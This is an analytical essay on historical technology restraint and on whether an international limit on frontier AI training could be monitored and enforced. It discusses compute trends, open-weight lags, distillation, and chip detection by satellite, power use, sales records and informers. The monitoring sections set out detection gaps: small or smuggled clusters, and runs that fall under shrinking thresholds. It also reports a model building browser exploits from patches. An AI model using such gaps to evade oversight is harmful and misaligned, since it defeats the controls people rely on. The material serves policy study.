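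The technologies in Maas's collection were held back for very different reasons. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Edward Teller planned a nuclear bomb with a yield of ten billion tonnes of TNT, but it was never built. A Soviet committee stopped an early version of the internet. Maas finds that cost, doubts about feasibility and infighting explain many of the cases, and that in a few the people in charge seem to have cared about risks, treaties or public pressure. He concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than rational self-interest would predict.

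The research group AI Impacts set a stricter test. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would fall on others, or for ethical reasons. Its researchers looked for possible cases by brainstorming, asking people and reading, then chose promising ones to study. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three completed investigations:

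- Geoengineering, here meaning attempts to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held back even small experiments.
- Nuclear power could have saved some countries billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year. Local protests grew into national movements, and accidents strengthened them.
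- Challenge trials, like the one Pfizer could have run by infecting volunteers, might have been worth trillions of dollars if researchers had used them earlier for covid vaccines. Ethics boards rarely allow them.

*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) explains how the restraint worked. Regulators are blamed if they approve something harmful but get little credit if they approve something good, so they tend to refuse. Limits on using a technology can also slow its development. For example, the cost of building nuclear plants fell with experience until about 1970, then rose as new rules and opposition reduced the number of plants and the chance to learn from them.

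Norms among scientists can be strong but fragile. Few researchers published on geoengineering until 2006, when the prominent climate scientist Paul Crutzen wrote a paper about it. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject had risen more than twentyfold.

### Were these technologies worth having?

Critics of such lists say most of the technologies were simply bad investments, which is a fair objection to many of Maas's examples. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive and dangerous, and ordinary aircraft did the job. Maas also lists as abandoned Project West Ford, an American plan to put half a billion copper needles in orbit to reflect radio signals, but the United States put the needles up in 1963 and lost interest largely because communication satellites worked better. He says electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early 1900s partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more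 masculine. Poor batteries are a simpler explanation, although better sales might have paid for better batteries.

Even AI Impacts' cases are less clear than the huge sums make them seem. Korzekwa says the biggest reason for doubt is that nobody knows who could have captured the value. A vaccine company wouldn't have earned a trillion dollars by ending the pandemic a month earlier, and no company gets paid for the lives that cleaner air saves. If a technology is worth $1 trillion to society but would earn the people able to build it only $10 billion, their restraint shows that they resisted a $10 billion incentive.

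One way to tell whether people gave up something valuable is to look at what happened where the restriction didn't apply. Italy banned nuclear power while France got most of its electricity from it, so Italy was evidently giving up something that works. European countries restrict genetically modified crops that farmers in the Americas grow on a vast scale. Violations are also evidence. Factories risked punishment to use CFC-11 illegally, which shows that the Montreal Protocol was holding back something people still wanted. By this test, a ban that nobody ever breaks is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems.

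People also forget the technologies they gave up, which creates the opposite bias. The machine gun is widely remembered, but a weapon that a committee rejected in 1955 may be recorded only in an archive, possibly a secret one. Maas adds that even when people remember such a project, they tend to assume that it could never have worked and that governments would have raced to build it if it could. He therefore thinks his count may be too low.

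Both biases are real, and neither Maas's list nor AI Impacts' can show which is larger. Both groups looked for cases of restraint, so their lists show that it happens but not how often. Kelly listed bans that had ended, so his list shows that bans end but not how often. A fairer method would start with everything that engineers or military planners seriously proposed in, say, 1950, and check whether somebody built each one and, if not, why. Until someone does that, any claim that people "always" or "hardly ever" resist a valuable technology is a guess.

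The evidence for older cases is also weaker than a list of them suggests. Kelly says that Japan's rulers outlawed guns for a century, while Maas says 250 years. Many historians doubt the ban was complete, since villages kept guns to protect their crops. Sandberg calls the content, length and effect of China's sea bans "highly debatable".

### What lasting restraint needs

Sandberg's review of past bans supports two of the conditions set out earlier: bans can work when the technology needs large, visible facilities or when few people want it. He adds that it helps if one authority makes and enforces the decision. None of the bans he examined was completely effective.

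CFCs and the Soviet programme, Biopreparat, suggest two changes to this list. The CFC ban held despite great demand because a substitute cost only a little more and a few producers controlled supply. Biopreparat was large and expensive, but outsiders couldn't tell what it was for. Size therefore makes a technology easier to control only if inspectors can distinguish the forbidden activity from a permitted one.

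Several of these cases support Jeffrey Heninger's argument in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that stopping innovation is easier than stopping a finished technology from spreading. This argument runs against much of the pessimism about prevention. Innovators in most industries cluster in a few cities, where they depend on investors, skilled colleagues and a prospect of profit. If regulation destroys a cluster, it usually doesn't reappear in another country. For example, no nuclear plant that an American company started after 1978 was finished until 2023, and countries that kept building still use designs from before 1970. Copying a technology is easier than inventing it because the copier already knows that it works and what it is useful for.

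Heninger's argument is persuasive for technologies with a doubtful payoff, but weaker when success looks likely and enormously valuable, because investors and governments then have a reason to rebuild the cluster elsewhere. He says that most of his evidence is for pauses of about 50 years, which is little help in judging whether a technology could be prevented for a thousand years.

Frontier AI lacks several of the features that helped restrain technologies in the past. Maas notes that restraint was more likely when success was distant and uncertain and there was nothing to sell along the way, or when one institution controlled the project. AI companies sell every intermediate version, and several of them are competing. Trager's general rule that "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful" is also discouraging.

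Korzekwa adds that rules as successful as those on nuclear power would still not be good enough if a single AI system could endanger the whole world.

The technologies that stayed under control all had low demand or a good substitute. It also helped when few groups were building the technology and when outsiders could detect a violation without the violator's cooperation.

| Case | Who wanted it | Cost and visibility | Substitute | How breaches came to light | How long control lasted |
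|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British textile machines | Foreign manufacturers | Moderate cost, easy to ship in pieces | Hand spinning, far slower | Port seizures and consuls' reports | Until 1843 in law, about 20 years at most for water-powered spinning |
| Strong encryption | Banks, software firms, privacy campaigners | Free to copy, invisible | Weak export versions | People published the code openly | Mostly lifted in 2000, long ineffective |
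| Biological weapons | The Soviet military, few others | Large programme disguised as civilian work | Nuclear weapons | An accident and a defector | Still banned, but the Soviet Union cheated for nearly 20 years |
| Human cloning | Very few people | Specialised clinic, many failed pregnancies | IVF and donors | No confirmed breach | Since the late 1990s |
| Gene-edited babies | Some parents and scientists | Small laboratory, easy to hide | Embryo testing | A journalist and the scientist himself | One known breach, in 2018 |
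| CFCs | Many industries | Few large producers, gas detectable worldwide | Other chemicals, slightly dearer | Air monitoring | Since 1987, with a large breach from about 2012 to 2019 |
| Mirror bacteria | A few researchers | Years of costly, specialised work | Mirror molecules without a living cell | No known breach | Since December 2024 |

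## How quickly does frontier AI become easier to build?

Control has lasted longest over technologies that only a few groups could afford to build. Frontier AI seems to be one of them, since each year's best models have tended to need more money and chips than the previous year's. But once somebody has trained a model, the cost of training an equally good one falls quickly.

### The rising cost of the frontier

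The compute that goes into notable AI models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, using figures from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimate, about 9.4 × 10^26 operations. The seven models with the highest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google.

Developers' total spending has risen steeply too. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Some of that money went to running models for customers rather than creating new ones.

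The supply of AI chips is still growing fast, though more slowly than before. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You, October 2026) reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reported that the total stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

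A disclosure from Anthropic doesn't quite fit this picture. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 operations (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). That is less than a ninth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the same day that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Claude models need, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If they make the same mistake about OpenAI's models, the estimate for Astra is too high.

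Vladimir Nesov, replying to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on LessWrong, guesses that Anthropic's largest models, in the Mythos and Fable series, are exceptions that used more than 10^26 operations. Even so, according to a Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 in a single training run, because better methods have lately improved models more than extra compute has. The report says he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Developers need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.

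If Kaplan is right, much of the money spent on frontier AI goes to finding out what works, and the final training run takes a smaller share than outsiders assumed. A later developer who learns the method can skip most of that experimentation.

### The falling cost of catching up

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of about six each year. This is hard to estimate because AI tests become too easy within months or years, so old and new models have rarely been tested on the same ones. Ho and colleagues used the overlaps between tests to put all the models, and the difficulty of all the tests, on a single scale. They then compared how much compute models from different years needed to reach the same point on that scale.

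If a capability takes 10^26 operations when somebody first achieves it, and that number falls sixfold a year, it takes 10^26 ÷ 6^3, or about 4.6 × 10^23, three years later. The table shows how much this result depends on the rate of decline. Its figures are for a developer who uses Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and gets about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second from each one.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Operations needed after three years | H100 chips needed to finish in 100 days |
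|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| Twofold | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 |
| Tenfold | 10^23 | 29 |

A training run on 29,000 chips needs a large data centre, while 130 chips fit in 17 ordinary AI servers. If each chip costs $2 an hour to rent and the computing needed falls sixfold a year, the bill drops from about $140 million to about $640,000. These figures exclude salaries, data and failed attempts. They also exclude newer chips, which would reduce the cost further.

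The sixfold rate is an average, and it may differ a lot between capabilities. Progress is probably faster in programming, where software can mark a model's work, than in laboratory biology, where checking an answer may take weeks. The rate also varies with the period and the type of training. An earlier study by Ho and others, which covered only pretraining between 2012 and 2023, found a rate of about threefold a year. The table is therefore best read as a range, and nobody can say in advance where a particular dangerous ability will fall in it.

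Using a capability is getting cheaper as well. Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, summarises research that found the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology fell. This has consequences for computer security. Epoch AI gave the open-weight model GLM 5.3 some security patches for Firefox, a browser with more than 200 million users, before the patches had reached those users. The model worked out which flaws the patches fixed and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in the November issue.

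### Rules for the frontier and rules for a fixed capability

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks people who want to restrict AI often confuse two aims. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A rule with a frontier target applies to whichever models are most capable at the time, for example by requiring their developers to report to a government. A rule with a fixed-capability target is meant to keep one ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, away from people who would misuse it, no matter how long ago a model first had it.

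Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept falling. Governments could at first watch a few mines and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Nuclear technology didn't develop that way, but Toner says AI that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

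This is why creation has a much bigger advantage over prevention when the target is a fixed capability. Suppose three groups can build something today, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of doing so despite a ban. If the number of capable groups stays at three, the chance that at least one builds it within five years is about 7%. If the number triples every year, reaching 243 in the fifth year, the chance is about 84%. The tripling is invented, but the number of capable groups will certainly rise if the cost falls 200-fold in three years. Their projects also become smaller and easier to hide.

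A rule aimed at the frontier mostly avoids this problem. Toner points out that export controls on chips can't stop someone from putting eight of them in a basement, but are much more realistic for limiting how many organisations can build clusters of several hundred thousand. Frontier companies remain few and conspicuous as long as staying at the frontier requires enormous resources.

Toner's distinction between the frontier and a fixed level of ability is sound, but a long ban on superintelligence would involve both. At first, the ban would target the frontier, since only the leading companies have much chance of building superintelligence soon. But superintelligence is also a fixed level of ability. If the ban lasted twenty years without slowing algorithmic progress, governments would have to keep lowering any compute threshold and eventually police groups far smaller than today's leaders.

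### How far behind are open-weight models?

Someone who wants a capability can also avoid the cost of training by waiting for a developer to release an open-weight model that has it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long that wait has been. For each major open-weight model, it counts the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well on the same index to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

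The best open-weight model in early December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. Earlier lags in Raschka's data were similar: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026. Open-weight developers have thus kept up with a fast-moving frontier.

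Other measures give longer lags. Using its own index, Epoch AI finds an average lag of 4 months since January 2026. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions. Developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on questions resembling the public ones, which probably explains part of the difference.

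Kimi's results show a similar discrepancy. It scored 55 on one widely used index, ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). But it came only 13th on Agent Arena, which ranks models by their performance in real users' sessions (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*).

Raschka acknowledges that his figures also leave out models that companies haven't released. 机器之心 reports that on Anthropic's internal index, an unreleased model from September scored 181.8 and one from November scored 186.3. Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, scored 179.4. Moonshot is therefore further behind the best existing models than it is behind the best public ones.

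Kimi's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 after heavy compression, so no ordinary home computer can run the model. But somebody with money can rent suitable servers, and a smaller model with the same abilities will probably follow. The evidence suggests that if a government restricted only the leading companies, a new capability would be available for download two to ten months after it went on sale.

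### Who can build near the frontier?

At least ten organisations can now train models that come within roughly six months of the best public ones on some major tests. They include six American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI) and four Chinese ones (Moonshot, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai, which develops GLM). This count is generous, because a model that scores well on these tests may be worse at other tasks. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, counts only four substantive providers of closed models.

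Ten organisations are far fewer than the companies that use AI, but more than the nine countries that have nuclear weapons. Two governments have jurisdiction over all ten, which makes them easier to restrain than if they were spread across ten countries. Computing power is distributed even more unevenly. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

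Even fewer companies make the equipment. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei design most of the others. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply most of the fast memory those chips need. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

If the governments of the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands agreed to restrict new chips, most other countries couldn't replace them for years. China is the most likely exception because it is trying to build a complete chip industry of its own, but Stewart reports that for now it is more exposed than the United States to supply chain disruption. Trade data suggest that smugglers have moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

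Controls on new chips don't affect chips already sold. Few owners have enough chips for a capability that needs 29,000, but thousands of companies and universities have enough for one that needs 130, and halting production at TSMC would make little difference to them.

### Shortcuts for followers

A follower can save a great deal of work through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The follower sends many problems to a stronger model, keeps its answers and any working it shows, and trains its own model to reproduce them. This takes less effort than trial and error because the stronger model has already found answers that work. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a set of small models trained on about 800,000 examples, which it had produced with the help of its large model R1. The small models were far better at mathematics than expected for their size.

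Distillation also works on a rival's model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and another Chinese company of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. A developer can make this harder by blocking suspicious customers, hiding its models' reasoning or keeping its best model off the market. Distillation mostly helps followers catch up with the original model and is a poor way to overtake it.

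Stealing a model's weights removes the lag for that model. The thief can train the model further, for example to remove its safeguards, and use it to help with research, but doesn't automatically learn how to build its successor.

AI-run research could matter more than either, because it would help a small team do the work of a large one. A large part of a follower's work is reproducing other people's results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce the results of published research about 20% of the time on one benchmark in 2024, and had nearly mastered the benchmark fifteen months later.

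Developers evidently believe their unpublished methods are worth protecting. The evaluation group METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is self-interested but plausible, and it suggests that followers would catch up faster if more of the leaders' methods leaked.

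The leaders can use AI for research too, usually with better models and more chips, so automation might lengthen the lag. They also have more customers to learn from. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback, which developers who only publish weights don't get. But a longer lag at the frontier wouldn't stop older capabilities from getting cheaper, and their cost might even fall faster if the leaders' improvements spread.

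### What could slow the followers down

The strongest reason to doubt that small groups will catch up so cheaply is that research needs a lot of compute. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools made engineers at a leading company about 1.6 times as fast, but made overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the work, and researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Better models have probably raised both numbers since, but a small team with 130 chips could still run only the experiments that fit on those chips, however good its AI assistants were.

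Many improvements also work only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a new model design saves 10% of the compute in a run of 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. If many real improvements are like this, some of the sixfold yearly gain is available only to developers already doing large runs, and the 4.6 × 10^23 in the example above is too low. Davidson guesses that this has only a small effect on whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more chips, the question his paper addresses. It could matter more for a group trying to match an old frontier model with a two-hundredth of the compute.

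Followers also depend on the leaders, who pay for the large experiments, show which approaches work, publish some of their methods and sell access to models that others can distil. Most of this would stop if governments halted work at the frontier. The cost of reaching a given capability is therefore falling partly because of the race, and it might fall more slowly if the race ended.

A halt wouldn't stop this progress entirely, because researchers could keep improving methods with the models and chips they already have. Suppose a halt reduced the yearly efficiency gain from sixfold to twofold. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would then come within reach of a group with a hundredth of that compute in about six and a half years, instead of about two and a half. So a halt that covered the leaders could also delay smaller groups by several years, even if nobody monitored them.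 The length of the delay depends on how much of the progress comes from the frontier, and there is no good estimate of that.

*backslashN's Shortform* raises the concern that there may already be almost enough unmonitored chips to build a dangerous model, which would undermine agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He roughly estimates that matching Claude Fable 5 would take about 10^26 operations even with the best methods of 2026, and that matching Fable 5.2 would take more. Runs of that size need tens of thousands of H100s for several months.

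## Could a limit on frontier AI be checked and enforced?

A training run on tens of thousands of chips is hard to hide. The most detailed plan for using this fact to prevent superintelligence is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The paper includes a complete draft agreement in fifteen articles. Scher and colleagues want to halt work toward superintelligence until people can build it safely, which they think could take decades.

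### What governments would agree to

The United States and China would lead the coalition. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, someone else would catch up in a couple of years. The Chinese company may now need less than six months, given how closely Moonshot has been following Anthropic.

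The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the rules limit training instead:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
- A run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. They may examine the code and data, and the developer may use only approved methods.
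- Nobody may use more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further.
- Anyone may do a run of less than 10^22 operations without asking.

These limits are very low. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is about 940 times the maximum for a new model, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above that maximum. Companies could keep running those models for customers. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than its training compute, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training.

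The agreement would also cover hardware. Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored building. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would then update the register every 90 days. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced chips, could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. Countries that stayed outside the agreement couldn't normally buy AI chips, which would give them a reason to join.

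Scher and colleagues concede that all this would have serious drawbacks. The world would go without useful AI abilities, industry and investors would lose money, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might expose secrets. They also accept that governments could abuse some of their new powers.

### Finding the chips

The search would begin with manufacturers' and distributors' records of who bought large numbers of chips. Owners would also have to register their chips, and other governments would compare the register with what they could find out for themselves.

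Satellites can detect large data centres, along with their substations, power lines and waste heat. One Nvidia H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling. Inspectors could visit every site with unusually high power use, including aluminium smelters, to check that nobody had converted it into a data centre. But 16 H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car, so satellites and electricity bills are of little use for finding the smallest clusters.

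The table gives Scher and colleagues' estimates of how fast a cluster could reach 10^24 operations and how soon authorities should have found it. It also lists the methods they rate most useful for international checks. They assume each H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, two and a half times the rate used for the training costs above.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 operations | When authorities should have found it | Most useful methods |
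|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, power data, sales records, inspections |
| 10,000 | About 28 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, power data, sales records, inspections |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, whistleblowers, black market monitoring |

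Most of the world's AI chips are in large clusters, so governments could start monitoring most of them within days. Scher and colleagues are less certain about smaller clusters in their notes than in the timetable itself. They call it unclear how hard a 1,000-chip cluster would be to find, and think anything below 100 chips may be quite difficult. They expect governments to have spent time looking before the agreement takes effect, and without that preparation the timetable would probably slip.

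The schedule also leaves a gap, since a cluster of 50 chips could finish a forbidden run in about eight months and authorities would have two years to find it. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 operations because they judged it too few to produce anything dangerous. If they are right, the gap matters little, but it would matter a great deal if better methods made such a run dangerous.

Smuggled chips are a bigger problem because even accurate sales records won't show where they went. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s to China. The $3 billion worth of chips that seem to have travelled through Malaysia would be about 96,000 H100s at 2025 prices, close to the lower figure. Even if inspectors found 99% of 100,000 smuggled chips, somebody who gathered the remaining 1,000 in one place could complete a forbidden training run in 12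 days.

Inspectors would have the most trouble with a government that was hiding its own project. The draft tries to encourage informers by banning retaliation, cancelling secrecy contracts and offering asylum to them and their families. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows the risk of relying too much on informers, since it ran for about fifteen years before a senior scientist defected. A secret AI project would be somewhat easier to expose, because besides staff who kept quiet, it would need chips from a handful of manufacturers.

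### Checking what the chips are doing

Finding a data centre doesn't show whether its owner is breaking the limit, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or run an existing one for customers. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, was hard to expose for a similar reason, because its facilities could also do civilian work.

With the methods of 2025, chips training a model together have to exchange far more data than chips running one, so inspectors could connect them with slow cables that make large-scale training impractical. Operators could also declare every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample of the jobs to see whether they got the same results. Cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic would provide further checks. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

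Much of the monitoring could use methods already in place at nuclear sites. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at these sites, and American regulators keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

On-chip mechanisms are much less mature. These would make a chip report its location and workload to inspectors, or prevent it from running without a valid licence. Existing chips have some security features, but a determined government could probably defeat them. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and others that mechanisms able to withstand covert attacks by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, while weaker versions could be available in months. More than a year after that estimate, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress. They are hopeful that engineers could fit such mechanisms to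 existing chips in one or two years, but only if inspectors already knew where the chips were. The agreement would therefore depend at first on people at the sites.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic about what inspectors could do. It proposes that they work alongside a company's staff, question them and examine the hardware. They could also use AI agents to search the company's data for signs of a violation. The article concludes that a slowdown is "already technically possible" and that only political will is missing.

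That seems right for known companies at declared sites, where an inspector who can read everything would probably notice a training run involving thousands of chips. But inspection doesn't address undeclared sites, and it is extremely intrusive, because an inspector could learn a company's best methods or see a military's secrets. Better technology would help most with the intrusiveness, by letting inspectors confirm that a computation was allowed without learning what it was.

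AI developers seem to think the tools need work. In July 2026, leading figures from all the major developers asked the American government to support building tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can check each other's compliance.

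Rivals can develop ways to check an agreement before they trust each other, though this took the United States and the Soviet Union a long time with nuclear testing. In 1974 they agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty didn't enter into force until 1990, largely because they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. In 1988 scientists from each country measured a test at the other's site. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits this joint experiment with helping arms control to progress.

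Scher and colleagues admit that it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. In August 2025 they thought existing models weren't obviously good enough at research for this to matter much. Amodei's warning that AI is now speeding up its own development weakens that assumption in the draft. An agreement signed now would have to monitor what people do with existing models as well as what they train, which Scher and colleagues expected to require more invasive controls.

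### A threshold that has to keep falling

A limit of 10^24 operations blocks a particular level of ability only while methods stay the same. If methods improve sixfold a year, the limit has to fall to about 4.6 × 10^21 after three years to block the same level. That is less than half of 10^22 operations, the threshold below which the draft requires no permission.

Scher and colleagues use the older estimate of threefold a year. The table shows how different rates would affect the agreement in three years. Its last column uses their figures for the speed of 16 H100s, the largest cluster anyone could keep without monitoring.

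| Yearly improvement in methods | Limit needed after three years | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1.5-fold | 3.0 × 10^23 | 7 months |
| Twofold | 1.3 × 10^23 | 3 months |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10^21 | 3.4 days |

In the first year, someone with 16 chips would have to run them continuously for two years to break the rule, which would deter most people. Three years later, at the sixfold rate, they could reach the same capability over a long weekend. To make the job take two years again, governments would have to lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters to 7% of one H100, which is less computing power than a single high-end gaming card has.

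The limit would affect many more people over time. At first it would mostly affect organisations with at least a hundred chips. After three years of sixfold improvement, it would affect anyone who could rent one H100 for about eight weeks, which costs around $2,600 at $2 an hour. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor ordinary computers on this scale, and think it would be wrong to do so even if they could.

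The draft's limit of 10^24 operations was judged safe for the methods of mid-2025, with a margin for progress. Some of that progress has already happened. If methods improve threefold to sixfold a year, 10^24 operations in December 2026 would achieve what took four to eleven times as many sixteen months earlier. The draft's numbers are starting points, and governments would need new ones before signing.

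### Can governments slow the research?

Scher and colleagues would address falling costs by restricting the research that causes them. The agreement would limit work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on spreading training across distant sites, and on designing or making better AI chips. An international office would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. People could still develop AI for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis.

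Scher and colleagues worry about sudden improvements as well as steady ones. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Another jump like that could leave inspectors little time to react. Someone might also find a completely different approach to AI that doesn't need many chips, and Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement wouldn't survive this.

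The number of people to watch is fairly small if it includes only technical staff at the leading AI companies, but very large if it includes everyone with some basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues estimate that these companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some basic technical knowledge. Each government would keep in touch with its own researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

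I think such a ban would greatly slow research. Most researchers want to obey the law, get paid and publish, and a ban would end most of the funding, conferences and large experiments that help methods improve. Governments have restricted knowledge before. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as restricted from the moment somebody produces it, unless officials release it. But the law failed to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing such information, because the government dropped its case.

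Stopping the research altogether looks much harder. Inspectors can't observe ideas the way they can count chips, and a few people with ordinary computers can test many ideas on a small scale. Davidson points out that some improvements appear only in large runs, so a small secret team couldn't find or confirm those. But existing AI models might do some of the forbidden research themselves, in which case a list of 5,000 people would cover less and less of it. People would also argue constantly about which research was forbidden, because a better method for training a medical model might work just as well for a general one.

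A ban that only partly succeeded would still be valuable. If it cut the rate of progress from sixfold to 1.5-fold a year, 16 chips would need seven months to match the original limit after three years, instead of three and a half days. But 1.5-fold a year compounds to about 58-fold over a decade, and the same chips could then match the limit in under two weeks. A halt of several decades would require research to slow almost to a stop, or governments to keep extending their control to ever smaller computers.

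The draft would let the head of the technical body lower a limit immediately for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous. After that, both the United States and China would have to approve the lower limit, so either country could make the agreement useless by refusing.

### What should a limit measure?

The main advantage of limiting compute is that inspectors can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they run. But the same amount of compute produces more capable models every year. A compute limit would also affect companies unequally. If outside estimates are right, a limit of 10^26 operations would have blocked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but not most of the models Anthropic released in 2026.

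Testing what a model can do addresses people's worries more directly than limiting compute does. But a test comes after training, when a dangerous model may already exist and someone could steal it. Testers can also underestimate a model, because a new way of prompting it may bring out abilities they missed. The draft therefore uses tests to decide when to lower the compute limits, not as the limit itself.

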